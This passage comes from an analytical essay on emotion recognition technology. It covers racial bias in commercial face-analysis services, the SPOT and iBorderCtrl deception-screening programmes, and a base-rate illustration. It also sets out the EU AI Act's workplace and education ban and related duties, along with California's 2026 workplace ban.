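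The gap persisted in Face++ when Rhue controlled for how much the players smiled. In Microsoft's service it disappeared as the smiles widened, so a Black player could avoid it by smiling more. Rhue did not know what any player felt, so she could not tell which scores were wrong. But differences in average mood do not explain well why a gap remained between players who smiled equally.

Rhue's results describe two products as they were in 2018, and developers can reduce such gaps. Cowen and Prasad report that their own model performed consistently across demographic groups. But they checked it against human labels. If labellers tend to see anger in Black faces, a model that reproduces this bias will pass the check.

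The same difficulty applies to multimodal language models, which process images and sound as well as text. These models can use some of the context that a face alone lacks, such as what a person says and where the conversation takes place, so the older results on facial expressions do not limit what they might achieve. But scoring a model's answers against viewers' opinions still measures only how well it agrees with viewers. A convincing test would compare its answers with what people reported feeling at the time and count how often it reported an emotion they did not have.

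### Screening travellers for deception

Weak inferences have had the most official support in border and airport screening. SPOT, an American airport programme that began in 2007, used officers rather than emotion recognition software, so it tests the theory behind such software but not the software itself. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by Congress's auditors, put the cost at about $900 million. By 2012 the government had deployed some 3,000 officers at 176 airports.

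The auditors examined reviews covering more than 400 studies and found that people detect deception from behaviour about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The government's evaluation had found that SPOT picked out more high-risk passengers than random selection. But the officers knew which passengers they had chosen at random, which may have affected how they treated them. "High-risk" also covered people with forged documents or prohibited items, whether or not they planned to attack an aircraft. Researchers studying a similar programme abroad found that its apparent advantage over random selection disappeared when they compared passengers with the same physical attributes, and they attributed the original result largely to profiling.

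Castro says privacy groups are reopening an old quarrel over SPOT by opposing emotion recognition. He may be right about their motives, but GAO's auditors had no such quarrel and reached a similar view of the evidence. He also argues that democracies, unlike China, can rely on oversight to prevent abuse. SPOT was already subject to oversight by GAO, which warned in 2010 that the government had deployed the programme without validating its scientific basis. In 2013 GAO recommended limiting the funding, but the Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) still found no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 behavioural signs on a revised list.

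GAO told Congress that, in reply to its auditors, the department had cited a 2013 report in which the research organisation RAND saw value in behavioural signs as part of a wider system. The most reasonable argument for automating the task is RAND's view that computers might eventually combine body movement, vocal stress and micro-expressions, which human officers cannot analyse in real time.

Between 2016 and 2019 the EU funded iBorderCtrl, a research project in which travellers answered an animated border guard's questions through a webcam while software checked their faces for signs of lying. The project ran trials with volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. In an early test on about 30 people, the software was roughly 75% accurate. The sample was very small, and participants who lie because a researcher asked them to have much less to fear from being caught than a smuggler does.

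Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued the EU agency that managed the funding because it had withheld documents about the project. The EU's General Court ruled partly in his favour in December 2021 but let the agency keep some material secret to protect commercial interests. The Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in September 2023. The case was about access to documents, so neither court decided whether the software worked or whether a border force could lawfully use it.

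Even a detector that was 75% accurate on real travellers would mostly flag honest people if few travellers were deceptive. In an invented example, 10,000 people cross a border and 1% of them, or 100, are deceptive. A detector that is right 75% of the time about both groups flags 75 of the deceptive travellers and 2,475 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 75 of its 2,550 flags are correct.

| Accuracy for both groups | Deceptive travellers flagged | Deceptive travellers missed | Honest travellers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
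|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75 | 25 | 2,475 | 3% |
| 95% | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| 99% | 99 | 1 | 99 | 50% |

A defender could answer that a flag only leads to a second check, and that a flagged traveller would be three times as likely to be deceptive as one chosen at random. But a SPOT referral took 13 minutes on average, and at that rate 2,550 checks would take about 550 hours. The results also get worse as the target gets rarer. If only one of the 10,000 travellers were deceptive, a detector with 99% accuracy would still flag about 100 honest people.

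The errors would probably also affect some people more than others. If the software misreads a woman because of a facial palsy or a habitual frown, it is likely to misread her again on her next trip. She might face a search every time she travels, even if the average error rate looks acceptable.

### What better accuracy would change

Better accuracy would answer several of Marda's objections if developers measured it against what people actually felt and achieved it for every group. Fewer applicants would lose jobs because of false readings. The software would no longer bring extra suspicion on Black and disabled people by misreading their faces. A government could also argue more plausibly that the technology served its purpose, as the legal test of necessity requires.

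Making emotion recognition more accurate would not reduce how much people are filmed, since an accurate system also has to watch everyone. It would give people more reason to hide their feelings and would worsen the conflict with the right to silence. It also would not prevent discrimination based on correct readings.

Greater accuracy could even make the problem of remedies worse. If a system is known to be unreliable, an applicant it labels hostile has some chance of persuading the employer to ignore the result. If the system is right 95% of the time, the employer has good reason to trust the result over her objection, and she still has no way to show that hers is one of the 5% of cases it gets wrong.

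## What the EU AI Act bans and what it leaves legal

European lawmakers accepted much of the scientific criticism of emotion recognition but banned the technology only at work and in education. The AI Act does not ban police, border authorities, shops or advertisers from using it.

### From the proposal to the final vote

The Commission's April 2021 proposal did not prohibit emotion recognition in any setting. The workplace ban came later (Global Workplace Law & Policy, *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace*, 2025).

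Marda and Jakubowska complained in 2023 that the proposal largely classified the technology as "low or minimal" risk, so that the only duty was to tell people about it. They were right about many commercial uses, such as a shop analysing its customers' faces. But the proposal's high-risk list included polygraphs and emotion detectors used by police and migration authorities, as well as software for assessing job candidates and monitoring workers. A lie detector for border guards, like the one in the iBorderCtrl trials, would have faced the strictest duties short of a ban. Marda and Jakubowska therefore understated what the proposal required in the settings that worried them most, though vendors could still have sold the technology in all of them.

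In April 2022 Parliament's lead committees published a draft report that still contained no ban, and the digital rights group Access Now criticised the omission in *EU Parliament’s Draft Of AI Act*. The following month, Access Now led the drafting of an amendment for a comprehensive ban together with EDRi and the European Disability Forum, according to its article *The EU AI Act proposal*. EDRi's *The EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a limited exemption for assistive technologies for people with disabilities, which could have allowed the aid for blind users that Castro defends. With this exemption, the coalition asked for less than ARTICLE 19 had in *Emotional Entanglement*. EDRi does not name ARTICLE 19 among the organisations that worked on the amendments.

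ARTICLE 19's role is clearer in 2023. Marda published her article with Jakubowska in February. In April, ARTICLE 19 signed a statement in which EDRi (2023) and its allies asked members of Parliament to ban the use of emotion recognition, whether based on biometric data or on other physical, physiological or behavioural data. Another copy of the statement, EDRi's *Make sure the AI act protects peoples rights* (2023), lists ARTICLE 19 among the drafters. The statement did not repeat ARTICLE 19's demand for a ban on design and export.

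In June 2023, Parliament adopted a position that prohibited emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education, with no exception for medicine or safety, and classed the remaining uses as high-risk. In the trilogue deal of December 2023, the negotiators kept the ban for workplaces and education, added exceptions for medicine and safety, and dropped the ban for law enforcement and border management. They met behind closed doors, so it is hard to tell what decided the outcome. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

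The campaign may well have helped move Parliament from its 2022 draft to its 2023 position. But the EU's data protection authorities had recommended a near-complete ban as early as June 2021, and nothing in these documents shows that ARTICLE 19 in particular changed the outcome. The influence of the science is easier to trace. Recital 44, which explains the ban, lists the technology's main shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues applied the same criteria in their 2019 review.

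The scientific doubts apply in every setting, so they cannot explain why lawmakers banned emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools. Recital 44 adds that employers and schools hold power over workers and students, and that intrusive systems could lead to unfair treatment. Yet a suspect in a police station or an asylum seeker at a border depends at least as much on the person operating the camera. A defender of the compromise could reply that courts and criminal procedure already restrain the police, but the recital does not make that argument.

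In *EU* (2024), released on the day of the vote, ARTICLE 19 welcomed the bans on social scoring and predictive policing but regretted that the Act "fails to completely ban" emotion recognition. It called the technology "fundamentally irreconcilable with human rights" and repeated its demand for a complete ban.

### Article 5(1)(f), phrase by phrase

The ban is a single sentence in Article 5(1)(f). The European Commission explains how it interprets the ban in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind the courts.

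The sentence first bans putting such a system on the market, putting it into service "for this specific purpose", or using it. This covers both the vendor who supplies a system in the EU and the employer or school that runs it. The ban does not cover research and development before a product reaches the market, or exports. A European company can therefore develop a system for reading pupils' faces and sell it to schools outside the EU, which ARTICLE 19 wanted to prevent.

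The next words are "AI systems to infer emotions". The European Commission interprets "emotions" broadly, so a vendor cannot avoid the ban by saying its product detects an angry "attitude". The Commission also treats inferring students' interest and attention as prohibited, and *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives a similar example. On that reading, a European school probably could not score attention from pupils' posture, as Hangzhou No. 11 continued to do after it stopped assessing expressions. A court might disagree, because attention is not among the emotions listed in Recital 18. Eye-tracking software may legally check whether a student is looking at forbidden notes during an exam, but not if it also looks for anxiety.

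The Act's general definition of emotion recognition includes "intentions", but the ban in Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* gives the example of software that analyses an employee's face in meetings to predict whether she plans to resign. The think tank doubts that the ban clearly covers this. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers intentions, and one passage of the Commission's guidelines supports that reading. The Future of Privacy Forum also finds it unclear how the ban applies when emotion recognition is a secondary function, for example in a tool that mainly transcribes meetings.

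The ban covers only systems that infer the emotions "of a natural person". A system that measures the general noise and mood of a stadium is outside the ban because it singles nobody out. One that counts angry faces infers individuals' emotions, but the ban would normally not apply to it either, since spectators are neither at work nor at school. The European Commission accepts that such cameras will also film the stewards, as long as the system is not meant to assess staff and the operator makes sure that staff are not disadvantaged as a result.

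The Commission also interprets "workplace and education institutions" broadly. A workplace can be an office, a car or a video call, and the ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. In education, the ban also covers admissions tests and online courses. A school may not require its students to use a language-learning app that reads their emotions, though a person may choose to use one.

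More questionably, the guidelines allow a call centre to use emotion recognition in staff training if the results are not shared with human resources and cannot affect promotion or any other part of the working relationship. They similarly allow it for student actors and teachers practising role-play, but Article 5(1)(f) contains no exception for training. In a small company, the person who runs the training may also decide on promotions, and an employee would struggle to prove that a poor score had influenced her manager.

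The ban has exceptions for "medical or safety reasons", which the European Commission interprets narrowly. Therapeutic uses require a certified medical device, and general monitoring of stress or well-being does not qualify. An employer may not use emotion recognition to look for burnout or depression, even if the employer intends to help, but may use it to assist an autistic employee or to make work more accessible to someone who is blind or deaf. The Act therefore allows, at work and in school, much of what the coalition's assistive exemption would have protected.

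The safety exception covers protecting life and health, so a warehouse cannot use it to catch thieves. A chemical plant might use it to monitor stress or poor concentration among people handling dangerous substances, but it must show that nothing less intrusive would work, limit how long and how widely it monitors, and keep the data out of performance reviews. National governments may protect workers further, for example by prohibiting medical uses at work.

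The table applies the Act and the guidelines to six cases.

| Case | Position under the AI Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its staff's anger by voice | Prohibited | The staff are at work. The guidelines allow only training with no effect on their jobs |
| The same software tracks customers' anger | Legal, but high-risk, and the company must tell customers | The customers are not at work |
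| An employer analyses a candidate's face in a job interview | Prohibited | The guidelines count recruitment as part of the workplace |
| Police analyse a suspect's face during an interrogation | Legal under the Act if other laws allow it, and high-risk | The ban does not cover policing |
| An alarm detects that a driver is falling asleep | Not emotion recognition | Fatigue is a physical state |
| Software infers mood only from the wording of a text | Not emotion recognition | Wording is not biometric data |

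A system that falls outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition may still be subject to other duties. An employer that uses a system to evaluate staff from the wording of their emails may be using a high-risk system, because the Act's high-risk list has a separate entry for tools that monitor workers' performance and behaviour.

### Duties for uses that remain legal

The call-centre example also shows that the ban can be hard to apply. A recording contains both the customer's and the employee's voices, so the company has to make the software ignore the employee. The Future of Privacy Forum says the guidelines deal only superficially with systems that could read both groups. A use that the AI Act permits can still breach the EU's general data protection law. The Forum describes how Budapest Bank used AI to analyse emotions in recorded calls. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority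 found that this breached the rights of both staff and customers, and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions.

Other permitted uses are closer to the ones Marda feared. The European Commission says that a supermarket or bank may use cameras to judge whether a customer is about to commit a robbery, if it has safeguards and does not track its employees. Companies may also use customers' voices or typing to choose which advertisements to show them. The separate bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation could cover such advertising, but only if it meets all the conditions of either ban, including that it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

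The Act classifies emotion recognition that it doesn't ban as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) repeat the doubts about the technology's scientific basis and explain how companies can tell whether they are selling it. They say an AI companion may be high-risk if its maker intends it to infer emotions from a user's voice or video calls. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the draft also classifies smartwatch systems that detect feelings from heart rate as high-risk.

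The main duties of the provider of a high-risk system are to manage risks, check the quality of its training data, document how the system works, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The provider must also have the system assessed and register it before sale. Public bodies must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

These duties could expose some of the worst products, such as one that gives Black faces higher anger scores. But the accuracy rule does not specify what a provider must measure accuracy against, so a company might satisfy it by reporting how often its system agrees with its labellers. Much will depend on the official technical standards, because the Act presumes that a system that meets them complies with the law. ARTICLE 19 objected that this leaves too much to standards bodies, whose structure is poorly suited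 to judging human rights.

Anyone harmed by a significant decision based on a high-risk system can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the system's role. This partly answers Marda's complaint about remedies. A customer could learn that a company refused her because of a "hostility" score, but the explanation would not help her prove that she had been calm.

The transparency duty covers the analysis of recordings as well as live use. According to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026), an organisation can inform people with a written notice, an icon or an announcement, provided the message is clear and reaches them by the time they are first exposed to the system. The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty does not require consent, so a shopper who sees the notice may be able to avoid the system only by leaving.

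### Police, borders and national security

Article 5(1)(f) bars a police force from using emotion recognition to judge its own officers, because they are at work, but does not stop those officers from using it on a suspect. The Act classifies emotion recognition systems used in interrogations as high-risk, along with polygraphs and similar tools for police and migration authorities. According to Recital 63, a high-risk classification does not make a system lawful under other rules, such as laws on polygraphs and emotion detection. A national court could still exclude the results from a trial or find that using the system violated the right to silence.

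Article 5(1)(d) may also ban some police uses of emotion recognition. It forbids predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Bundesnetzagentur gives the example of police predicting a riot from individuals' biometric data alone. But the ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment based on objective facts directly linked to a crime. An officer who already has a witness statement could therefore try to justify an emotion reading as additional support.

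Police also have more freedom to keep the technology secret. *Sistemi UI za biometrično kategorizacijo in prepoznavanje čustev* (2026), by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the transparency duty does not apply when the law permits a system for detecting, preventing or investigating crime and safeguards other people's rights. Police and migration authorities register their systems in a non-public part of the EU database. A suspect may therefore never learn that software flagged her expression, which makes it even harder to contest the result.

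The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service could use emotion recognition for those purposes without meeting any of the Act's duties, although national law and human rights treaties would still apply. The exemption depends on what the system is used for rather than which agency uses it. The European Commission says in its draft guidance on facial identification that the rules can apply to intelligence operations carried out for law enforcement.

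### The law in December 2026

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, national authorities have been able to fine companies that break it up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the authorities' capacity varies. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus*, written by lawyers and promoted by Microsoft, reported in July 2026 that governments were still setting up national authorities. The Budapest Bank decision shows that a determined regulator can act against emotion recognition, but it was made under data protection law and predates the Act.

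The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment to the Act, left Article 5(1)(f) unchanged. It banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also gave the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole supervision of some providers, including most companies that build a product on their own general-purpose AI model. The AI Office, instead of a national authority, would therefore supervise an emotion recognition product built this way.

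For emotion recognition, the delay matters most. The transparency duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but the high-risk duties will not apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, a shop that analyses its customers' faces has to tell them but does not have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, data or oversight. Marda and Jakubowska criticised a similar arrangement in the original proposal. Police who qualify for the transparency exemption do not even have to tell people.

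According to CMS, a company that puts a system on the market before December 2027 can keep supplying the same model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor could therefore sell interrogation software to a police force in 2027 and have almost three years before the duties applied. These delays give companies a reason to launch early, so Marda's warning about acting before a market has customers to defend is relevant.

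California has also banned emotion recognition at work. The bill became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026). Employers may not use AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect data from the nervous system. State laws generally take effect on the following 1 January, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. The ban does not depend on biometric data, and its definition of surveillance covers communications, so it appears to include software that infers mood from the wording of emails. In other ways it is narrower than the EU's, since it protects employees but not pupils, its definition of an employee does not mention job applicants, and it has exceptions for safety and for some aviation, space and defence work. The penalty is at most $500 per violation.
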